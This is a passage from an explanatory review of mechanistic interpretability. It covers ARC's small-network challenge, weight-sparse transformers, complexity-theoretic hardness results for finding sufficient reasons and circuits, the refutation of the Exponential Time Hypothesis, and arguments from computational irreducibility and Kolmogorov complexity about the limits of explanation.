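| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
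|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far.

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the end of the example. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest. Without the 5, the largest number is 3, so neuron 6 holds 3 − 2 = 1. The difference between the two neurons shows that the 5 was the largest number and that the largest of the others was 3. Neuron 1 ignores the number one place further back. Ignoring a number in this way is useful for finding the second-largest, and ARC used the idea to design a 22-neuron network that ignores each of the ten positions in turn and is right 99 percent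 of the time.

The explanation of the trained network covers only these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the 95.3 percent well.

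ARC published a challenge to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights and is at least as precise as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The challenge tests ARC's conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, that such a method always exists. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over many altered networks. It would regard success on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough, and it considers full understanding even harder.

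Several readers took up the challenge. One found a formula that explained 99.2 percent of the variation in four neurons. It combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, using coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. But the reader had derived only part of the formula from the network's weights, and had not worked out how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

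Martin Keane went further by setting all the inputs except the largest two to zero. The network then got every answer right, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. On these simpler inputs, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable, so all the steps combine into one linear formula for each pair of positions. Keane found that the network's hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights turn its position on the spiral into a position in the list. The mechanism differs depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. This explains a good deal about how the network gets answers right. But the accuracy ARC wants to derive depends on how often the other eight numbers cause mistakes, and the simplified inputs remove that effect.

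### Networks trained to be readable

The five neurons that ARC could describe had few strong connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to give a whole language model this property in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

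The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the rest of the model held at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall performance on Python code. Removing a circuit from the intact model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on that circuit.

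The smallest example is a circuit that closes strings, which are pieces of quoted text, in Python. A string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same rule applies to double marks. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues drew all of them. These parts have 41 connections in total, and the other 32 presumably matter for other text.

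Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the circuit would fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. It also added an extra bracket when an earlier comment contained unmatched open brackets. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

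This result is impressive because the explanation predicted mistakes on unusual inputs, where rival explanations tend to make different predictions. But the description of the bracket circuit is incomplete. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description omits other parts that have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test of faithfulness, in which researchers replace the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random text instead of averages.

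*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined individual weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, unlike in dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so together with the explained weights they make up a large share of the network. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

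Sparse models make explanations much easier to find and shorter to write. But according to Gao and colleagues, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and for every token they produce. Better software could remove some of this inefficiency. But the chips that run neural networks are fast because they multiply large blocks of adjacent numbers, and scattered weights don't fit into blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

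One way to avoid that drawback is to keep the dense model and use a sparse one only to explain it. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activity at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. These results are preliminary, and a bridged model is another kind of replacement model, so it could also match the original's outputs by a different mechanism. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the sparse-model approach as a whole "a very ambitious bet" and says that much work remains before it could explain the company's most powerful models.

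### What small networks can show about large ones

ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters. This is a persuasive argument for testing methods on small networks first, because a method that can't fully explain 16 neurons, even when every weight is known, probably can't fully explain billions.

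Larger networks are not necessarily harder to explain. The clock-arithmetic network has about 226,000 weights, over 500 times as many as ARC's unsolved network, yet researchers can describe it far better. The comparison is a little unfair, since Nanda and colleagues did not have to meet ARC's standard. Still, their task has an exact mathematical solution, and their network was large enough to implement it cleanly. A network with only 16 neurons has to use each for several purposes, and Keane found that switching off almost any of them hurt accuracy badly. Gao and colleagues also found that widening a sparse model, without adding nonzero weights, made it more capable and easier to interpret. A network of 432 parameters may therefore be harder to explain per parameter than a large one, although nobody has measured this directly.

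Partial understanding may also be enough for a particular question. It is possible to predict that a Python model will make mistakes on long lists without a complete account of how it works. Even in the 432-parameter network, a single output is easy to explain in one sense. For any list, each neuron is either on or off at each step, so the difference between two logits is exactly a sum of ten terms, one for each number in the list. The terms show how much each number contributed to the choice of, for example, position 3 over position 7. They don't explain why the terms have the weights they do, and those weights can change when a different number switches a neuron on or off.

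Whether the same holds for a complete account of a large model is a matter of judgement. Gao and colleagues think it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), by contrast, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that models with trillions of parameters are explainable in principle and differ from other computations only in their complexity. ARC's plan also assumes that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than it was for the training process to find the behaviour. The director puts the chance of that at less than 50-50.

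## Theorems on how hard explanations are to find

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Since 2020, researchers have used it to study how hard it is to find explanations of neural networks. In their theorems, an explanation is full if the inputs or neurons it names are enough on their own to give the output. A full explanation always exists, because it can name every input or neuron, so the theorems are about how hard it is to find a short one.

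### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². The class P consists of the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. At size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in a practical amount of time.

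The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group quickly, since it has only 44,850 pairs of people. But nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300. The class NP consists of problems like this, where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

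A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A fast method for any of them would mean that P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, but the question was still open in December 2026.

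Some problems seem to be harder still. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether there is a solution that passes a check. Solving a problem at the next level, called Σ₂ (Sigma-2), means deciding whether there is a solution that survives every possible challenge, like a move in a game that works against any reply. Even checking one candidate solution requires ruling out all the challenges, which can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem.

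NP-hard problems can also become manageable when one of the numbers in them is small. Suppose we want k people who between them include at least one person from every friendship in a social network. A known method takes about 2ᵏ multiplied by the size of the network in steps, which is only about a thousand times the size when k = 10. Researchers call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable. Finding k people who are all friends with each other seems harder, because every known method has k in the exponent of the network's size. Among a million people, there are more than 10⁵³ groups of ten to try. Problems at least as hard as this one are called W[1]-hard, and theorists believe none of them is fixed-parameter tractable.

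### Sufficient reasons and minimum changes

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied two questions about a single output. They used models whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is also 0 or 1, and they illustrate the questions with an automated journal editor that has rejected a paper:

- A sufficient reason is a set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other values are. For example, the editor may reject every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content.
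- A minimum change is the smallest alteration to the input that would give a different output. For example, the editor might have accepted the paper if it had a better motivation and two fewer formulas.

Let M(x) be the model's output on input x. A set of values in x is a sufficient reason if M(y) = M(x) for every input y that has the same values in those places. A minimum change, which amounts to a contrastive explanation, is an input y with M(y) ≠ M(x) that differs from x in as few places as possible.

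Both questions are easy for a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, which adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a perceptron accepts a paper if

5a + 3b + 2c + d − 4 ≥ 0

where each letter is 1 if the paper has a certain good quality and 0 if it doesn't. A paper with all four qualities gets a total of 7. To find the minimum change, we remove the most important qualities first. Without a the total is 2, and without a and b it is −1, so the minimum change is two qualities. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep the most important qualities first. The quality a alone is enough, because the total is at least 1 even if the other three are missing.

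A multilayer perceptron has additional layers of neurons between input and output. Ranking its inputs doesn't work because the effect of one input can depend on the others. A multilayer perceptron can also compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) acts as NOT, and one that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) acts as AND. A method that could answer these questions quickly for every such network could therefore also quickly solve any logic puzzle built into one.

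Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons with decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions where no question appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are the best-known type.

| Task | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
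| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count the accepted inputs, with some values fixed | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"coNP-complete" means as hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution, and "#P-complete" means as hard as counting all the solutions. In the last row, perceptrons still have an advantage that the table doesn't show, because a program can approximate their count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this for all multilayer perceptrons.

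The third row matters to anyone who relies on an explanation. Checking a proposed change to the input takes one run of the network, but checking a sufficient reason means ruling out every exception. If a network has 100 binary inputs and the explanation fixes 20 of them, there are 2⁸⁰ ways to fill in the rest. A short sufficient reason can therefore take a great deal of computation to verify.

The results for decision trees suggest some caution in interpreting these theorems, because they show that the shortest explanation can be hard to find even when a good, somewhat longer one is available. People generally consider small decision trees readable, and anyone can explain a tree's output by listing the answers on the path it followed. That list is a sufficient reason for the output, but often not the smallest one, and finding the smallest is NP-complete.

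Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. Both fall into the same complexity classes in the table, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Using a finer measure, they showed that the minimum change is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36, provided the weights don't have too many digits. This result assumes that the classes in a certain hierarchy of complexity classes are all different.

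For a language model, a sufficient reason would be a set of words in the prompt that guarantees the next word no matter what replaces the others. For the prompt about the barking dog, that set might have to include nearly every word, since a replacement could change the topic or tell the model to write something else. In practice, people would probably accept a set that makes the output likely under ordinary replacements, which is a weaker standard than the theorem's.

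### Finding the smallest circuit

The same kind of question applies to a network's internal parts. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the network's output when a researcher deletes all the others. Their basic problem starts from a multilayer perceptron M, an input x and a size limit u. The task is to find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that

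C(x) = M(x)

or to report that there isn't one. This is the local version. In the global version, C has to match M on every possible input.

They proved that the local version is NP-complete by showing how to disguise the search for a group of friends as a search for a circuit. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are all friends with one another, Cat is also friends with Dan, and Dan is friends with Eve. To find out whether the five include three mutual friends, we can build a network with four layers:

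1. one input neuron, set to 1
2. five person neurons, which copy the input
3. five friendship neurons, each of which computes ReLU(p + q − 1) from its two people, so that it is active only if both are present
4. one output neuron, which gives 1 if more than two friendship neurons are active

The whole network has 12 neurons and outputs 1. We want a circuit of at most 8 neurons that also outputs 1. It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three active friendship neurons, so it can include at most three people. Three people with three friendships among them must all be friends with one another, so the only such circuit contains Ann, Ben and Cat. For Fortnow's 300 Facebook users, the corresponding circuit would have 45,152 neurons. A fast method of finding the smallest circuit in any network would therefore find groups of friends quickly, and P would equal NP.

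The construction also shows why keeping a network shallow doesn't help. The network it produces has at most four layers, one input and one output, and all its nonzero weights are 1. The other quantities, including the size of the circuit, depend only on the number of friends we are looking for. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the problem is W[1]-hard even if all of these are small at once. Limiting both depth and width makes the problem tractable, but only because that limits the total number of neurons.

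So looking for a very small circuit may not save much effort in practice. The language model described at the start has about 2.3 million MLP neurons, and there are more than 10⁶⁷ ways to choose 12 of them. The theorems apply to multilayer perceptrons, but transformers contain these, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are also relevant to finding circuits of neurons in language models.

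The global version is Σ₂-complete, one level higher. A program can check a local circuit by running the circuit and the network once each on the input. To check a global circuit, it has to compare them on every input, and a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why some circuits match a model on a set of test sentences but fail elsewhere. The reason may also be simpler: when a method only looks at some inputs, nothing ensures that the circuit it finds will work on others.

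The difference between the levels also affects which tools researchers can use. A program can translate any NP-complete problem into SAT without making it much larger, and SAT solvers can often solve formulas too large to search exhaustively. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these solvers for local circuits. The global version has no such translation unless the two levels turn out to be the same.

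When an exact answer is too expensive, computer scientists usually look for an approximate one. Adolfi and colleagues considered several kinds of fast method:

- one whose circuit is never more than a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest
- a scheme that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, given more time for higher accuracy
- three kinds that allow rare failures, namely a wrong answer on a few inputs, a small chance of a wrong answer, or a small chance of running for too long

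Under standard assumptions, none of these exists for smallest sufficient circuits. Ruling out the second kind does not by itself rule out a method that always gets within, say, a factor of two of the optimum.

Several related problems are also hard. Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes a given output is NP-complete. The same is true of finding a small set to patch with activity from an input y so that the network gives y's output on a collection of other inputs. Counting the sufficient circuits for one output is #P-complete, so there is no known fast way to count the alternative circuits a researcher has overlooked.

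Two questions are easier to answer. A program can quickly find all the neurons that are active above some level on one set of inputs and below it on another, such as pictures with and without a dog. It is also feasible to check whether an output stays the same when any combination of neurons in a given set is removed, as long as the set is small. This check is similar to the completeness test Wang and colleagues ran on their circuit of 26 attention heads.

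### An easier question

Adolfi and colleagues propose a less demanding target, the quasi-minimal circuit. It must give the right output, and the researcher must know at least one neuron in it, called a breaking point, whose removal would change that output. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point.

A network with 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tested a million of them per second would take about 13 days to be sure of finding the smallest circuit. With 60 neurons, the same search would take about 36,500 years. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, we can delete the neurons one after another and check the output each time. If the output first changes when we delete the 13th neuron, we put that neuron back and stop. The 28 neurons that remain are a quasi-minimal circuit, and the 13th is its breaking point. This takes at most 40 deletions,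 as long as deleting every neuron would change the output.

Binary search is even faster. We delete the first 20 neurons at once. If the output stays the same, we try the first 30, and if it changes, we try the first 10. Halving the range each time takes about six tests to find a point where deleting one more neuron changes the output.

The quicker answer loses most of what makes a circuit useful as an explanation. The smallest circuit might have 5 neurons, while ours has 28, and we know of only one that matters. The rest could all be necessary, or most of them could be irrelevant. If we had deleted the neurons in a different order, we would probably have found a different circuit with a different breaking point. We also tested only one input, so we don't know whether the circuit works on any other.

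Adolfi and colleagues argue that many existing methods in effect solve this easier problem. They discuss one by Conmy and colleagues, which goes through the components one at a time and removes each one that has little enough effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain the unnecessary connections that Shi and colleagues found in published circuits. Attribution graphs can likewise be pruned quickly despite the theorem, because pruning doesn't establish that no smaller set of nodes would be enough.

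### Circuits with guarantees

There are intermediate standards between a quasi-minimal circuit and the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network of six parts to distinguish four standards. The network takes two bits, a and b. Its parts compute b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b, and 0, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of these values are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals b.

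| Circuit | Standard | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Parts 1 to 5 | Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| Part 1 | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works |

Each of the second circuit's three parts is necessary if the other two stay. But parts 2 and 3 both compute a and cancel each other, so someone could remove both and keep only part 1. This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, because then a circuit that fails without one part also fails without that part and others. In such cases, a locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove several such links between the behaviour they require of a circuit and the standard of minimality that a search can reach.

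Their main aim is to replace tests on sample inputs with proofs. A circuit that matches the network on 1,000 images might fail on an image that differs from one of them by an invisible amount. They therefore require that

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of a given input

where the double bars measure the size of the difference between the two outputs. This covers infinitely many inputs, so it is stronger than the local standard, but it is still much weaker than the global one. A second guarantee concerns the parts outside the circuit. Instead of choosing one replacement value for each, Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to work for every set of values that those parts could take on inputs from a chosen region.

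To prove the first guarantee, they connect a copy of the circuit and the full network to the same input and treat the pair as a single network. They then run a verifier on it, a program that computes limits on how far a network's outputs can vary over a region of inputs. If the limits show that the two sets of outputs can never differ by more than δ, the circuit has a certificate. For speed, verifiers often compute limits that are looser than necessary, so a circuit can fail to get a certificate even when its outputs always stay within δ of the full network's.

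The total time for a search is the time per check multiplied by the number of checks. For a network with n parts, Hadad and colleagues show that finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes on the order of log n checks by the halving method, or n if the program tests the parts one at a time. Finding a locally minimal circuit takes up to the order of n² checks, because removing one part can make another unnecessary, so the program has to go through the remaining parts again. With 1,000 parts, the three searches would take about 10, 1,000 and up to 1,000,000 checks. At one minute per check, that is about ten minutes, 17 hours and up to nearly two years.

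Their experiments used image networks that are standard in verification research. The circuits they found came with certificates, while even tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling. Images suit this approach because a small change in pixel values gives another realistic image. The guarantee's meaning is less clear for a language model, where the nearest different prompt differs by a whole token.

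### Worst cases and trained networks

All of these hardness results concern worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every network, assuming that P and NP differ. The proofs use networks designed to contain a hard puzzle, and a network trained on text or photographs may contain nothing similar. Fortnow likewise argues that even if no fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, SAT solvers and neural networks could still solve the cases people care about. Finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is also NP-hard in general, yet ordinary training finds weights that work well.

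The theorems also require the output to match exactly, and they mostly concern the smallest explanation. Someone might be satisfied with a circuit three times larger than necessary that reproduces a logit to within 5 percent. Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as a topic for future work. The theorems don't address whether anyone would understand the result, since a circuit in this sense is only a list of neurons.

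Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks might be easier to explain than the worst case because their internal structure makes circuits easy to find, but they write that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They cite experiments in which existing methods found circuits that were unfaithful or larger than necessary, which they see as a sign that the worst-case results reflect real difficulty. They add that researchers would have to describe any helpful structure precisely before designing methods that use it and come with guarantees.

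This reply is a reasonable argument against assuming that circuits are easy to find. But the experiments show that particular methods failed, which could have other causes, such as a misleading choice of replacement values or a model that has no small circuit for the task. To show that finding circuits in trained networks is computationally hard, researchers would need to measure how the time to find provably smallest circuits grows with the size of the network.

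If a network carries out a behaviour in many redundant ways, a search is more likely to find one of them, but there are also more competing explanations to choose between.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time methods, but it doesn't determine how slow the best method has to be. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps and one that takes 2 to the power of √n are both slower than polynomial, but with 10,000 variables the first needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second only 2¹⁰⁰. To set a more specific limit, theorists have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps.

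In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that an AI model had found. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and dates the core of its algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it without human input. Both results have versions that the proof checker Lean has verified. Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in its running time is at most a constant times

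n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. But the running time is still far more than polynomial. The refutation doesn't change which problems are NP-complete or settle whether P equals NP.

The theorems on explanations also still hold, because they don't depend on the hypothesis. Barceló and colleagues relied on standard separations between complexity classes, such as P ≠ NP, and on the hierarchy of classes in their comparison of 6 and 36 layers. Adolfi and colleagues generally relied on P ≠ NP and on the conjecture that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. Hadad and colleagues give upper limits on the number of checks, which need no such assumption.

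The falsity of the Exponential Time Hypothesis indirectly weakens the support for the second conjecture of Adolfi and colleagues. The hypothesis would have implied the conjecture, because under it every method for finding k mutual friends has an exponent that grows in proportion to k. As Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences, so the conjecture could still be true. The results on shallow networks and small circuits are somewhat weaker as a result, but the NP-completeness results are unaffected.

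Claims that these searches must take fully exponential time no longer have a basis. For example, the hypothesis implied that finding the largest group of mutual friends takes time exponential in the square root of the number of friendships. In the network that disguises this problem, each friendship is a neuron, so finding the smallest circuit would have taken time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of neurons. Nobody can now infer that from the hypothesis. The 2⁴⁰ subsets in the 40-neuron example are only what a search would check if it tried everything, and nobody ever proved that no faster method exists.

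The refutation doesn't give a faster way to find circuits either. The new algorithm applies to SAT with conditions of limited length, and Fortnow points out that it doesn't lead to faster algorithms for other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is probably true of searching for circuits, since the formula would need variables for the network's arithmetic as well as one for each neuron.

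Even for SAT, the improvement appears only at sizes that no computer will ever handle. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's constants that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use. Anyone who wants to find a small local circuit by translating the problem into SAT would therefore still use the solvers that existed before October.

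## Whether explaining can be cheaper than running

An explanation that is hard to find can still save work later if it covers enough inputs. For a single prompt, one forward pass already establishes the output, so tracing how a model continued the dog prompt with "barking" only adds work. The extra work is worthwhile if it helps somebody understand the model or predict its outputs for prompts they haven't run.

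Suppose that finding an explanation takes as much computation as 100 forward passes, and that using it on a new prompt takes a tenth of a pass. Explaining N prompts then takes 100 + 0.1N passes, compared with N for running the network. For ten prompts, that is 101 passes instead of 10, and for 10,000 prompts, it is 1,100 instead of 10,000. Explaining takes less computation beyond about 111 prompts. But if using the explanation takes as much computation as a forward pass, it never saves computation, however many prompts it covers.

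### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that the outcomes of some processes can't be worked out with less computation than running them takes, and calls these processes computationally irreducible. In the intuitive definition given in *Explaining Emergence* (2023), the only way to know step n of such a process is to go through the n − 1 steps before it.

Wolfram's usual examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that a program updates by a fixed rule. Under one rule, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour was black. If we start with one black cell, the black region grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we know without working through the steps that it has 2,000,001 cells after a million steps. Under another rule, called rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour was white turns black if it or its right neighbour was black, and a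 cell whose left neighbour was black turns black only if it and its right neighbour were both white. The pattern looks random in places, and there is no obvious formula for it.

The intuitive definition excludes a process if somebody can reach step n by a slightly different series of n − 1 steps, though we would still want to call that process irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, gave a formal definition that allows for this. They proved that if a process meets the definition, no method computes its nth state faster than simulating it does.

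Irreducibility is different from NP-hardness, which describes how work grows over many inputs. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that we can't put a machine with one fixed input into a complexity class, but can still ask whether its run has a shortcut. However, Zwirn and Delahaye's definition concerns how much computation it takes to reach step n as n grows, so it is an awkward fit for a forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers, such as 80. It better suits a model that writes thousands of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before.

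### Wolfram's argument about neural networks

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied the idea to trained networks, using a simplified substitute called a rule array. This is a grid in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, and the choice of rule for each cell corresponds to a network's weights. A program trains the array by changing one cell's rule at random and keeping the change unless it makes the result worse.

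In one task, a pattern starting from a single black cell had to survive for exactly 50 steps. Training found many solutions, most of which looked complicated and had no visible mechanism. A person could solve the task by putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place, but training normally missed this solution. For tasks in logic, Wolfram also built arrays step by step from formulas, which were understandable but considerably larger than the arrays training found.

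Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results. We can follow every step of such a process, but we can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of it. If we forced networks to be understandable, they would lose access to irreducible processes and probably much of their ability.

The experiments don't establish this. Some programs have no shortcut, but that doesn't show that a particular trained network is one of them. Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the arrays look, and writes only that "we can expect" the processes to be irreducible. But the weights of the clock-arithmetic network don't look like trigonometry, and Nanda and colleagues still found that the network adds angles on a circle. Rule arrays also learn by random changes to single cells, while ordinary training adjusts all the weights a little at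 a time, so the two may not produce equally messy solutions.

A process without a general shortcut can still have aspects that are easy to predict. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* demonstrates this with cellular automata. The method is to group neighbouring cells into larger ones, look only at every few steps, and search for a rule that describes how the larger cells change. It worked for some automata in each of Wolfram's classes, including at least one that is irreducible and can carry out any computation. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, concludes that almost all cellular automata can be simplified this way if the groups are large enough. However, the simplified version may also lack a shortcut, and it may leave out what somebody wanted to know.

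Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility" and doubts only whether they match anything we care about. For language models, we can find out only by examining them. The Texas step in the Dallas example seems to be a useful pocket. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their failures could just as easily come from weak tools as from irreducibility.

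### How much a shorter explanation must get wrong

A different argument concerns the length of an explanation. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is:

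if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The proof takes two lines. If g agreed with f on every input, then the program for g would also compute f. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

The error that the theorem implies can be tiny. For a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, an explanation could be wrong in only one of about 10³⁰ cases and still be consistent with the theorem. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest program that gives the same outputs, not with the network itself. If a clock-arithmetic network gets every sum right, "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" gives all the same answers, although it doesn't describe how the network finds them. The theorem limits length rather than running time, so an explanation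 as long as the network might still take less work to use.

Rao derives a much larger error for functions chosen at random, where a short explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The proof counts the possible explanations, and the count is small enough only for explanations up to about 18 percent of the length of the full table of outputs. Rao states the result for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which can't be right. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries. An explanation could list the first 900,000 and answer 0 for the rest. It would be about 14 percent shorter than the table, but for a typical random function it would be wrong on only about 74,000 inputs, or 7 percent.

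Even the corrected result doesn't apply to trained networks, because they are very different from random functions. A table of outputs for 100 yes-or-no inputs needs about 10³⁰ bits, while 70 billion 16-bit weights take about 10¹² bits. The gap theorem rules out only zero error, and an error on one input in 10³⁰ is negligible by any ordinary standard. The theorem therefore doesn't support Rao's conclusion that no regulation can require unrestricted capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once.

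Rao's results do support the distinction between one input and many, since an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover inputs close to a given one. In a small enough neighbourhood, the output of a smooth function hardly changes, so a single number describes it well. Rao extends this to larger neighbourhoods by dividing them into small pieces, but the proof omits the bits needed to store a different value for each piece.

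*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Wolfram or Rao, claiming that the valuable part of a language model's ability is exactly the part nobody can explain. It argues from a comparison with expert systems, which are programs made of explicit rules. But even if people can't write enough rules by hand to match a language model, they may still be able to find rules inside one. Arithmetic is useful, for instance, and researchers have explained a good deal of how networks do it.

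### Proving accuracy without trying every input

When a task is small enough to check completely, we can measure how much computation an explanation saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

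There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them and count the right answers. The researchers estimate that this brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) operations. If each input had five numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion inputs.

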